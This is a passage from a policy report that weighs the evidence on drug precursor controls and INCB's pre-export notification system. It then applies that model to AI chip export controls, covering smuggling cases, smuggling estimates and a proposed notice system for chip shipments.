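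The foreword to INCB's *Precursors and chemicals frequently used in the illicit manufacture of narcotic drugs* (2019) refers to a "low level of diversion from international legitimate trade" but gives no figure. The same report discusses a "large-scale diversion" of acetic anhydride in 2016 and 2017. Even if diversion from legitimate trade is low, drugs could still be plentiful, because traffickers have other sources of chemicals.

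### How an interrupted time series works

The closest evidence comes from 26 studies of wider precursor controls, 24 of which use a method called interrupted time series analysis. Researchers model how a monthly figure, such as the price of cocaine, behaved before a new rule, then estimate how far it departed from that pattern afterwards.

Suppose a gram cost $100 when a rule took effect, and the price had been rising by $1 a month. If that trend had continued, the price would have averaged $106.50 over the next year. If it actually averaged $130, the better estimate of the rule's effect is $23.50, rather than the full $30 increase. The usual model also adjusts for seasonal patterns and for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous month's.

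The main danger in these studies is attributing a change to the control when something else happening at the same time caused it. Researchers often check for this with a comparison series, such as marijuana prices, which a rule on cocaine chemicals should not affect. If cocaine and marijuana prices both jump, the cause is probably something broader. But the check cannot detect an outside event that affected only cocaine. Giommoni and colleagues judged the studies reasonably sound overall, but saw a high risk in seven that outside events had influenced the results.

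A study's choice of outcome also matters, because fewer seizures may mean either less cocaine or less policing. A higher price together with lower purity is better evidence of a shortage.

### The largest reported effects

A team led by James Cunningham produced 12 of the 26 studies and reported many of the largest effects. The table gives the team's main results for cocaine and heroin, and for methamphetamine after Mexico's controls.

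| Control | Reported change | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| US controls of 1989: cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4%, seizures down 28% | 1–2 years |
| US controls of 1989: heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40%, seizures down 27% | 2–5 years |
| US control of sodium permanganate, December 2006: cocaine | Price up 100%, purity down 35%, seizures down 22%; past-year users down 32% | Little or no recovery by 2011 for supply, or by 2014 for users |
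| Mexican limits on pseudoephedrine imports, November 2005 | Treatment admissions down 12% in Mexico and 11% in Texas; no change in US users | About a year |
| Closure of a Mexican chemical company, March 2007 | Treatment admissions down 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas; past-year US users down 35% | Until 2008 for admissions; possible partial recovery in 2013 for users |

The 1989 US law comes closest to a test of advance notice. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) lists its provisions, which included 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. But companies also had to keep records and report suspicious deals, and officials could suspend shipments and bar customers. Companies notified their own government, so the law did not test whether a foreign regulator's check adds anything.

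A narrower US rule from 1995 covered large shipments of a cocaine solvent to most of the Americas. It applied to exports, deals that US brokers arranged between foreign countries, and goods passing through the United States. Cunningham's team found that the price of cocaine rose by 25 per cent but purity and seizures did not change. This is weak evidence that export controls on their own reduce supply.

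### Doubts about the cocaine results

The effect of the 2006 rule would be remarkable if it were real. Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan's *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (2016) estimated from a US household survey with 723,283 participants that the number of people who had used cocaine in the past year fell by about 1.9 million after the rule. According to Giommoni, the drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins wrote that the team's work had to be either the century's most important research on drug policy or wrong.

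Giommoni's most serious objection is about timing. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to American streets, but the team found changes as soon as the rules took effect. The team argued that drug makers had no stockpiles of the chemicals, which could explain why production fell at once, but not why cocaine already on its way became scarce. Traffickers who expected a shortage might have held back supplies, though this is speculation.

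Another explanation is that Colombia changed its drug policy. In July 2006 a new defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, moved the emphasis from destroying coca plants to disrupting production and trafficking. Cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent between 2006 and 2009, and the authorities shut down 26 per cent more laboratories. Seizing finished cocaine affects a later stage of the supply chain, so this explanation fits a quick change in the United States somewhat better. The heroin and marijuana comparisons cannot rule out the policy change as a cause, because Colombia's campaign was mainly about cocaine.

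*Uncle Sam's Cocaine Nosedive*, a paper on the American decline, finds no consensus about the cause. It lists the reduced availability of sodium permanganate as one possible factor, along with more manual eradication of coca, more seizures, instability in Mexico and weaker US demand. The rule may well have contributed, but crediting it with the whole decline would be a mistake.

Data from other countries would help settle the question. Giommoni and colleagues point out that if the US rule disrupted South American production, other countries that import cocaine from there should have had similar shortages. A sharp fall in supply in several of them at about the same time would make the chemical explanation much more convincing, especially if cocaine reached them by different routes.

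### Closing companies that divert chemicals

The methamphetamine results from the 1990s are better supported because other researchers found similar effects. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the 1995 closure of a US company that had diverted precursors. In California, hospital admissions and arrests related to methamphetamine fell by about half. The price returned to normal within four months, and admissions, arrests and purity were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months.

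Cunningham's team credited a federal law that took effect in August of the same year with cutting hospital admissions in California by 48 per cent and arrests by 51 per cent. Both groups were probably measuring much the same fall. That makes it more likely that losing a source of precursors mattered, but it is hard to separate the effect of the law from that of the closure.

The Mexican company in the table is the case closest to the problem PEN Online tries to solve. The authorities made criminal complaints about falsified import permits and accused the company of illicitly importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine, about four times the weight of all the ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that governments reported seizing in 2023. Stopping such an importer early could matter a lot, but the studies measured the effect of closing the company, not the chance that a notice would have exposed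 it.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The team estimated that the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by about 277,000, or 45 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 686 to 554,000.

Giommoni found that the team dated Mexico's earlier controls inconsistently. Two of its studies use November 2005, when Mexico began to cut imports. A third also uses January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to strengthen its controls, and reports a 62 per cent fall in the most potent form of methamphetamine from that date. Giommoni found no proof of deliberate manipulation, but choosing a date because the data change there would make almost any policy look effective. This is one reason he wants researchers to register their methods before they start.

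### How supply recovers

Only 14 of the 37 interventions in the 2025 review were effective. A 2011 review by Rebecca McKetin and colleagues covered only methamphetamine controls in North America and found that seven of the 15 had an effect. The reductions ranged from 12 to 77 per cent, and two of the largest followed company closures. McKetin's team traced most of the failures to other sources of precursors or to imported methamphetamine.

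Giommoni and colleagues' totals suggest that a control's effectiveness depends on where in the supply chain it applies. Five of ten wholesale controls were effective, as were both company closures, compared with seven of 25 retail controls. This is mildly encouraging for PEN Online, which deals with wholesale trade. The numbers are small, though, and a control could count as "effective" just because police found fewer small laboratories.

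*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that some US state laws on cold medicines cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but found no change in consumption or price of the drug. Because states introduced their laws at different times, those that had not yet acted served as a comparison.

Freylejer and Orr's 2023 study, which the 2025 review also covers, helps to explain this. They found that the laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, and that Mexican producers then gained market share. However, they found that prices rose by about 30 to 55 per cent, depending on distance from the border, so the two studies disagree about prices. Imports still offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that the laws would otherwise have caused.

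Traffickers adapted in Europe too. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) studied the Czech Republic, the only European country in the 2025 review. It found breaks in most of its data series around the time the country tightened its rules, but a break only means that the pattern changed. According to Giommoni and colleagues, arrests and poisonings did not fall, apparently because more organised groups began bringing in precursors from neighbouring countries.

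### The value of a temporary shortage

A control can be worthwhile even if the drug supply later recovers. In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2024; Scott Cunningham, not James) conclude that early controls were probably worthwhile. Illegal producers adapted over time, but lawful buyers of cold medicine still faced the restrictions. PEN Online's lasting burden falls mainly on regulators and exporters, and is probably much smaller than the burden of restricting sales of cold medicine to the public. PEN Online could therefore be worthwhile even if its effects were modest and temporary.

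Even a temporary shortage can save many lives. US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), Kasey Vangelov and colleagues use government data and Reddit discussions to argue that there was a major disruption in supply, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". If precursor controls caused even a fifth of a one-third fall in deaths, and the fall lasted only a year, they prevented about 5,000 deaths.

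Deaths also fell in Canada, which has very different policies, so a purely American explanation is less likely. But the decline in Canada does not show that precursors were the cause. Driscoll's *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026), a University of Maryland news article about the study, calls precursor restrictions the "most likely" reason, a stronger claim than that of Vangelov and colleagues, who wrote "possibly".

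Critics suggest other causes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that a supply shock may have contributed but puts more weight on safer drug use and access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions that many of the people at highest risk may already have died.

The decline began in mid-2023, before China widened its export permits in 2024 and 2025 and before PEN Online helped stop the three-ton shipment, so neither can have started the decline. The Chinese permits may have helped it continue.

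### Drug availability in 2026

*Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA), reports that availability in Europe remains high for every type of drug. EU countries seized about eleven times as much methamphetamine by weight in 2024 as in 2014, and nearly six times as much cocaine. Better policing may explain some of the increase, but it is hard to reconcile with a lasting shortage.

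EUDA credits international controls with a fall in seizures of chemicals for making synthetic drugs, from 178 tonnes in 2023 to 64 tonnes in 2024. This is uncertain because the latest treaty listings took effect only in December 2024. Suppliers may have switched before then, or EUDA may also be referring to earlier listings.

Production does not seem to have fallen along with the seizures. EU countries dismantled 252 methamphetamine laboratories in 2024, 184 of them in Czechia, compared with 250 the year before. They also dismantled more amphetamine laboratories (110, up from 93) and MDMA (ecstasy) laboratories (59, up from 36). Preliminary data for 2025 include two tonnes of new, uncontrolled substitutes in Spain. Precursor seizures may therefore have dropped because producers had moved to chemicals that the authorities were not yet looking for.

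Cunningham's team reported that controls had their longest-lasting effect on the supply of cocaine. WBHM's *The record-breaking cocaine boom* quotes a UNODC finding that world cocaine production has reached another record. Chemical controls have not prevented this, though production might be even higher without them.

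## Advance notice and smuggling in the AI chip trade

Governments have controlled drug precursors for decades, but the US has controlled AI chips only since October 2022. The chip controls are stricter than the precursor rules in one way, because many exports need the US government's permission. But none of the main US or Chinese rules requires the exporting government to tell the importing government about a shipment before it leaves.

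An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations at once. Companies usually buy the chips in servers that hold eight each, and a large data centre has thousands of servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts exports of the chips because it fears that rival countries could use them to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, as its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

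BIS rates chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

### Licences and notices

A company that needs a licence cannot ship until its government approves. If it only has to notify its own government, it can normally ship after a set time unless officials object. PEN Online adds a notice to the importing government. The table shows what the main chip rules require instead.

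| Rule | What a company must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US exception for less powerful chips, 2023 | Notify BIS 25 days ahead | Apparently in force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Notify BIS of small orders and get a licence for large ones | Never enforced, and formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
| US policy on China and Macau, January 2026 | Get a licence, which BIS considers case by case | Apparently in force |
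| US rule on remote access and five risky destinations, November 2026 | Get a licence, or report the sale if the buyer is American | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Chinese registration rule, October 2026 | Register exports of listed technologies in advance | In force |
| US Chip Security Act | Equip exported chips with a way to detect diversion | Not yet law |

### The 25-day notice to BIS

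The US rule most like a pre-export notification is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in 2023. It lets companies send certain controlled chips to China, Macau and other embargoed destinations without a licence if they notify BIS first. BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* regulation excludes chips in the top performance category that are designed or marketed for data centres. The exception therefore mostly covers powerful gaming and workstation chips, along with some slower data-centre chips.

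The company must give at least 25 calendar days' notice, ten more than US law requires for precursors. It must state the chip's TPP and its performance density, which relates TPP to the chip's size. It must also send a data sheet or similar document showing how it markets the chip, since a seller could otherwise present a data-centre product as a gaming card.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License exceptions* page adds that a notice may name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and that a distributor may not be a party to it. These rules are stricter than the EU's precursor rules, which do not require the end user's name. But one NAC notice can cover many shipments to the same end user, up to a total quantity and value that the company may base on estimates of future sales. BIS therefore learns less about when individual shipments occur than Australian regulators,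 who ask for a notice for each consignment of precursors.

During the 25 days, BIS can tell the company that it needs a licence. If BIS has not been in touch by the last day, its tracking system shows whether the company may use the exception or must apply for a licence. The company has to enter a confirmation number in its export declaration, so it can't export just because BIS hasn't replied. The 25-day count stops if the government shuts down because Congress hasn't funded it, which delays exports rather than letting them through unchecked.

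*BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) reports that BIS has warned companies not to expect routine clearance. Nvidia released a slightly slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China that stayed below the control threshold, which suggests that it did not want its sales to depend on the exception. If officials often responded to a notice by requiring a licence application, the notice would in practice be an extra step in licensing.

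NAC is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the withdrawal of that rule did not in itself abolish the exception. BIS was still publishing instructions for NAC notices in August 2026.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, would have introduced licensing for chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. In most countries, it would have exempted small orders, of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for each recipient. Companies would only have had to notify the US government of these sales.

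The rule's main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Formal withdrawal took another 18 months. Because the rule was not enforced, nobody knows whether the notices would have helped BIS spot a buyer who split a large order among several companies.

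Until January 2026, BIS reviewed licence applications to export powerful data-centre chips to China and Macau with a presumption of denial. It now considers some case by case, including those for Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a product's exports to China may not exceed half of its US sales. BIS does not list this policy among the changes in its November rule, so it presumably still applies.

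The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened controls elsewhere by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". If the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, the exporter needs no licence but must report the transaction. The destination country's government receives neither the licence application nor the report.

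These governments would presumably like to know which companies are about to receive the chips, because they may face penalties for smuggling through their territory. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Singapore is reviewing the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

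In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for anyone exporting US-made AI chips or moving them through the country, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. The rule covers chips leaving the country, which smugglers are unlikely to declare. If officials also knew which chips had come in, they could ask an importer to show them any that it had not declared for export.

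The November rule also covers remote access, such as a Chinese company using a chip in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. Since 2009, BIS had taken the position that providing computing power this way was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

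Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit can apply to several linked data centres together, and that a data centre may need a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. A notice sent before export could identify the building and its owner, but not a customer who signs up a year later. Precursors don't raise a similar problem, because chemicals such as acetic anhydride can't be used remotely.

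### China's controls on AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of the 40 concern AI, and the draft would ban exports of 14 and require permission to export the other 26. The AI technologies include methods for designing AI chips with components side by side on a shared base or stacked in layers. The list covers know-how, so it would affect a company that licensed a chip design abroad but not one that only sold finished chips.

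EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a separate duty to register exports took effect on the same day. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Chinese government can therefore learn about a transfer before it decides whether to restrict that technology permanently.

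Companies register with their own government. Chinese officials have experience checking with foreign regulators through the non-objection letters for some precursors, but the registration rule does not make use of that experience.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on chip smuggling, would rely on checks after export. Introduced in May 2025, it would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The options include inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

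A computer at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Real networks are slower than light, so a late reply proves little. The method can confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but it can't find a missing one.

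The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

A House committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would apply when chips are exported or change hands abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the criticism seems right, because a company that knows when an inspector is coming has time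 to prepare.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law soon is as part of the annual US defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version of the defence bill that the House passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. By mid-November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's version. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

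Advance notice could lead an importing government to discover a false buyer before the chips leave the United States, while a location check could later reveal that a real buyer had passed them on. The bill would not give the importing government either kind of information.

### Chips that went through third countries

US prosecutors have described a similar route in several recent cases. A company with a plausible name buys the chips, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven people charged between November 2025 and October 2026, two of whom have pleaded guilty. The charges against the others are still allegations.

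The oldest of the four cases involves Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that did no real estate business, according to the US Justice Department. The department said in November 2025 that the defendants had sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China in late 2024 and early 2025. Investigators stopped two further shipments of ten H100 systems and 50 H200s. The defendants used Malaysia and Thailand as transit countries, but the department's announcement does not suggest that either government knew about the scheme.

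At the time, a company needed no US licence to send these chips to a buyer in Malaysia who would keep them there. A notice would have given Malaysian officials a company name and an address to check, much as Kenyan officials could check whether a pseudoephedrine importer had a permit. They might still have found nothing wrong, because a small technology company could plausibly have ordered 400 A100s, which fit in about 50 servers and don't need a large data centre.

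The Diffusion Rule would probably not have made much difference to this shipment. The 400 chips total about 2 million TPP, less than a tenth of what one recipient could have received in a year without a licence. BIS would have received a notice, but it would have been no better able to tell whether the Malaysian buyer was genuine.

In another case, the importing country, Singapore, charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but the government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination. The investigation had begun with an anonymous tip.

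Advance notice would have been most useful here. Singaporean officials would have learned the buyers' names and the size of the orders before the servers arrived, without needing an informant. They could have asked where the companies planned to install equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the servers then went on to Malaysia, which would have needed a notice from Singapore as well. Otherwise Singapore might have accepted a sale to a real local company, and nobody would have checked that company's customer.

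The largest case concerns servers from the US manufacturer Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert servers containing US AI technology to China. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, puts the value at at least $2.5 billion. The nominal buyer was a company in Southeast Asia, and the defendants allegedly used fake equipment to mislead a US inspector.

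The $2.5 billion is the buyer's total purchases over about two years. The Justice Department traced about $510 million of servers to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. Faisal's total of $974 million for all four cases seems to include only the $510 million for this case. The rest would be about $4 million for the Florida case, $160 million for one in Texas and $300 million for one in California.

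A notice would have shown the importing government that one company was buying an unusually large number of servers. If each cost about $400,000, $2.5 billion would pay for roughly 6,000, and running them would take at least 60 megawatts. A local official can ask the electricity company whether the buyer has a connection that large. This would be a better test than counting machines in a warehouse, because fake equipment can pass a count but will not use much power. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

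The Super Micro buyer was also harder to catch than a shell company, because it really existed and placed the orders. An importing government that checked only the buyer's registration would probably have approved the orders. The Romanian company that supplied methamphetamine makers was hard to catch for the same reason.

Notice would have helped least in the Texas case. Prosecutors say people in the scheme relabelled the chips and misdescribed them in the shipping papers. Any notice based on those papers would have described ordinary computer parts. The fentanyl precursor labelled as an antacid presented the same problem.

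Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner whom the authorities accuse of helping to send the servers to China. *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (Dent, August 2026) describes a prosecution in Taiwan. Notifying the importing government is unlikely to stop chips shipped directly to China, because the Chinese government has little reason to enforce US controls.

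Companies that do run data centres can also come under suspicion. *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline from ChinaTechNews.com, recounts a New York Times report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, is suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. The report relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has proved the allegation. If it is true, officials checking a notice before export would have found a real company with a real use for chips. They would have had to return later to see whether the chips were still there.

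### How many chips reach China illegally

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate depends on indirect evidence, such as news reports about smugglers and their customers.

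The prosecutions give a rough lower figure. If each chip and its share of a server cost $30,000 to $40,000, $974 million would have bought about 24,000 to 32,000 chips. That is about a fifth of the think tank's middle estimate for 2024 alone, although the cases cover a longer period. Including the full $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would raise the number to between 74,000 and 99,000, but prosecutors have not traced all of those servers to China.

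Like the precursor cases, these cases include only smuggling that investigators found, so they can't show whether smuggling is rising. More attention from prosecutors probably explains some of the increase in the dollar totals during 2026. The January 2026 policy could also have reduced smuggling of the H200, since some Chinese buyers can now hope to get it legally, but it gives them no legal way to get Nvidia's newer and faster chips.

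Even so, diversion seems to be far more common in the chip trade than in the notified precursor trade. Nvidia sold several million data-centre chips in 2024, so 140,000 smuggled chips would be a few per cent of sales. Governments seized only about three litres of acetic anhydride for every 100,000 litres in the notified trade, though traffickers must have obtained more. If 3 per cent of chip orders were headed for smugglers, officials who checked 100 orders at random would find about three of them on average, and probably more if they concentrated on new buyers in Southeast Asia.

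## A pre-export notification system for AI chips: design and objections

If a few per cent of chip orders really go to smugglers, checking buyers before export could catch more diverted orders per check for chips than it does for precursors. No published proposal appears to name PEN Online or the INCB as a model for chips, so the design below is this report's own adaptation of the precursor procedure.

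### Who has proposed tracking chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) come closest to proposing a pre-export notification system for AI chips, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty would require 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips. The sending and receiving countries would coordinate, a technical body would have to approve the transfer, and a register would record the serial numbers. The technical body would have much more power than INCB, which can question a shipment but can't forbid it.

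The treaty also has a different purpose from PEN Online. It would limit how much computing power anyone can use to train AI and ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Other proposals are mostly for registers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a register that owners would have to update with the new owner and location whenever chips change hands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that makers, sellers and resellers report transfers of chips with unique identifiers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds approval before export and uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. *Nuclear Arms Control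 Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that governments tell an international body which advanced chips are on their territory and where. Uppsala University (2026) proposes an inspection body that would use semiconductor export data and power-grid data.

A register can show where a chip should be, but it does not by itself give the importing government time to check a buyer. The two American proposals closest to current export law would not give it that time either, because the information would go to the US government. CNAS (2025), the think tank that estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled, suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens chips to chemical precursors, but it proposes that sellers apply for licences naming the chips, the recipient and any intended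 transfers.

A US draft rule from early 2026 would have involved foreign governments more directly. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might have needed their own government to give Washington assurances. For orders approaching 200,000, US officials might have inspected the sites. The US government withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

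Most of the treaty proposals borrow from nuclear or chemical weapons agreements because they are meant to verify limits on AI itself. Chip smuggling is in some ways more like the diversion of drug precursors, since both involve a large lawful trade in which a small share of buyers lie about who they are.

### What a notice would cover

The system should cover finished AI chips and the servers that contain them, but not parts. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before the chip reaches a customer. Requiring a notice for each crossing would make the useful notices hard to find.

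Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would also be a reasonable threshold for requiring a notice. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000 and cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists and most small laboratories would be exempt. The threshold should apply to the total a buyer and its affiliates order within a year, because smugglers would otherwise avoid the notice by ordering 15 at a time.

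The number of notices would be manageable. Ten million chips a year, shipped in orders of 512, would produce about 20,000 notices, compared with more than 34,000 on PEN Online. Smaller orders would raise the total.

| Precursor notice under article 12 | Possible chip notice |
|---|---|
| Chemical and quantity | Model, number of chips and total TPP |
| Exporter and importer | The same, with each company's ultimate owner |
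| Consignee, if known | Consignee and end user |
| Point of entry and date of departure | The same, with the address where the chips will run and its power supply |
| No serial numbers | Serial numbers, by the day of departure |

The manufacturer may not know weeks ahead which units it will pack, so it could add the serial numbers last. These numbers matter more for later inspections than for the first check. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

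US exporters already file much of the other shipment information electronically before export, and BIS and customs officers can read these filings. BIS would mainly need to add the place of use and determine when it may share the data with foreign governments.

### Who would send the notices and run the system

Under the precursor treaty, the government of the territory the goods leave sends the notice. The same rule would suit chips, because many never pass through the United States. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and companies assemble servers in several countries. BIS should receive a copy of every notice for chips subject to US export controls, wherever the shipment starts.

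Taiwan's political status would complicate a UN treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections.

INCB would need a new mandate to take on the work, since its powers come from the drug treaties. A small secretariat could instead read all the chip notices and look for patterns that no single government can see, as INCB does for precursors. If one new company ordered 400 chips in each of five countries, the secretariat could alert all five governments.

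Membership is harder to settle. Nearly every government can join PEN Online because nearly all of them say they want to stop drug trafficking. If China joined a chip system meant mainly to enforce US controls against China, Chinese officials could see which third countries had chips and which companies to approach. So the system would probably have to start with the United States, the main manufacturing countries and a few importers, unless Washington and Beijing had agreed on limits that both wanted to verify.

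The participants could start without a treaty. The United States never joined the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, but it sends the EU more export notices under that scheme than any other non-EU country does, according to the European Commission's *Synthesis Report on the Operation of Regulation (EU) No 649/2012* (2022). It sends them under its own national law.

The effect of an objection would still depend on the exporting country's law. BIS can refuse a licence where one is required. Allen and Goldston found that US allies can generally impose some controls on advanced chips but often have no equivalent of the US list of restricted companies. An allied government might therefore receive a well-founded objection but have no legal power to hold the goods. Each participant should establish that power in law before it joins.

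The importing government could have 15 working days to reply, as under the EU's precursor rules, and could be asked to acknowledge the notice within the first five. The exporting authority would then know early on whether somebody was dealing with the case, and could telephone before the deadline if no acknowledgement had arrived.

The duty to notify should pass to whoever buys the chips. For perhaps five years, an owner who wanted to send them abroad would have to notify its own government, which would inform the governments of the new importing country and the original exporter. Domestic sales would need a shorter report. After that, most chips would have lost enough value that notification would matter less, though the governments could extend the period for models still in demand.

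### A shipment of 512 chips to a reseller

Suppose a US manufacturer wants to ship 64 servers, each with eight H100s, to a reseller in a Southeast Asian country that takes part in the system. The servers would cost roughly $15 million to $20 million, and their 512 chips have a combined TPP of about 8.1 million. The reseller says a local data-centre company will use them all.

On Monday 1 March 2027 the manufacturer files the details with BIS, which finds nothing wrong in its own records and sends the notice the same day. The importing authority has until 22 March to reply. An official there acknowledges the notice on 3 March and calls the data centre's electricity supplier. Servers like these draw about ten kilowatts each, so 64 of them need about 640 kilowatts before cooling, but the building has only a 250-kilowatt connection.

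On Friday 12 March the official objects and gives this as the reason. The reseller then says that the data centre ordered only 16 servers, and that the reseller planned to sell the other 48 from stock. This could well be true, because resellers often buy before they have a customer. But a smuggler's front company would say the same thing, and the official cannot check customers the reseller has not found yet.

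The manufacturer files a corrected notice for 16 servers, the importing authority accepts it, and BIS allows the export of their 128 chips. The other 384 chips stay with the manufacturer until the reseller finds buyers, and each sale then needs its own notice. The reseller doesn't store them, though that would be more convenient, because chips in a warehouse are switched off and nobody can check their location over a network.

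The manufacturer adds the serial numbers when the 16 servers leave, and the importing authority confirms their arrival. Some months later, an inspector checks a sample of the servers at the data centre. PEN Online lacks the step of confirming arrival, which could have raised an earlier alarm over the missing French shipment of precursors.

In 2029 the data centre decides to sell ten of its servers to a company in a neighbouring country. It notifies its own government, which sends a notice to that country's government and a copy to BIS, and a new reply period begins. If the neighbouring government finds that the buyer has no premises, the export does not go ahead.

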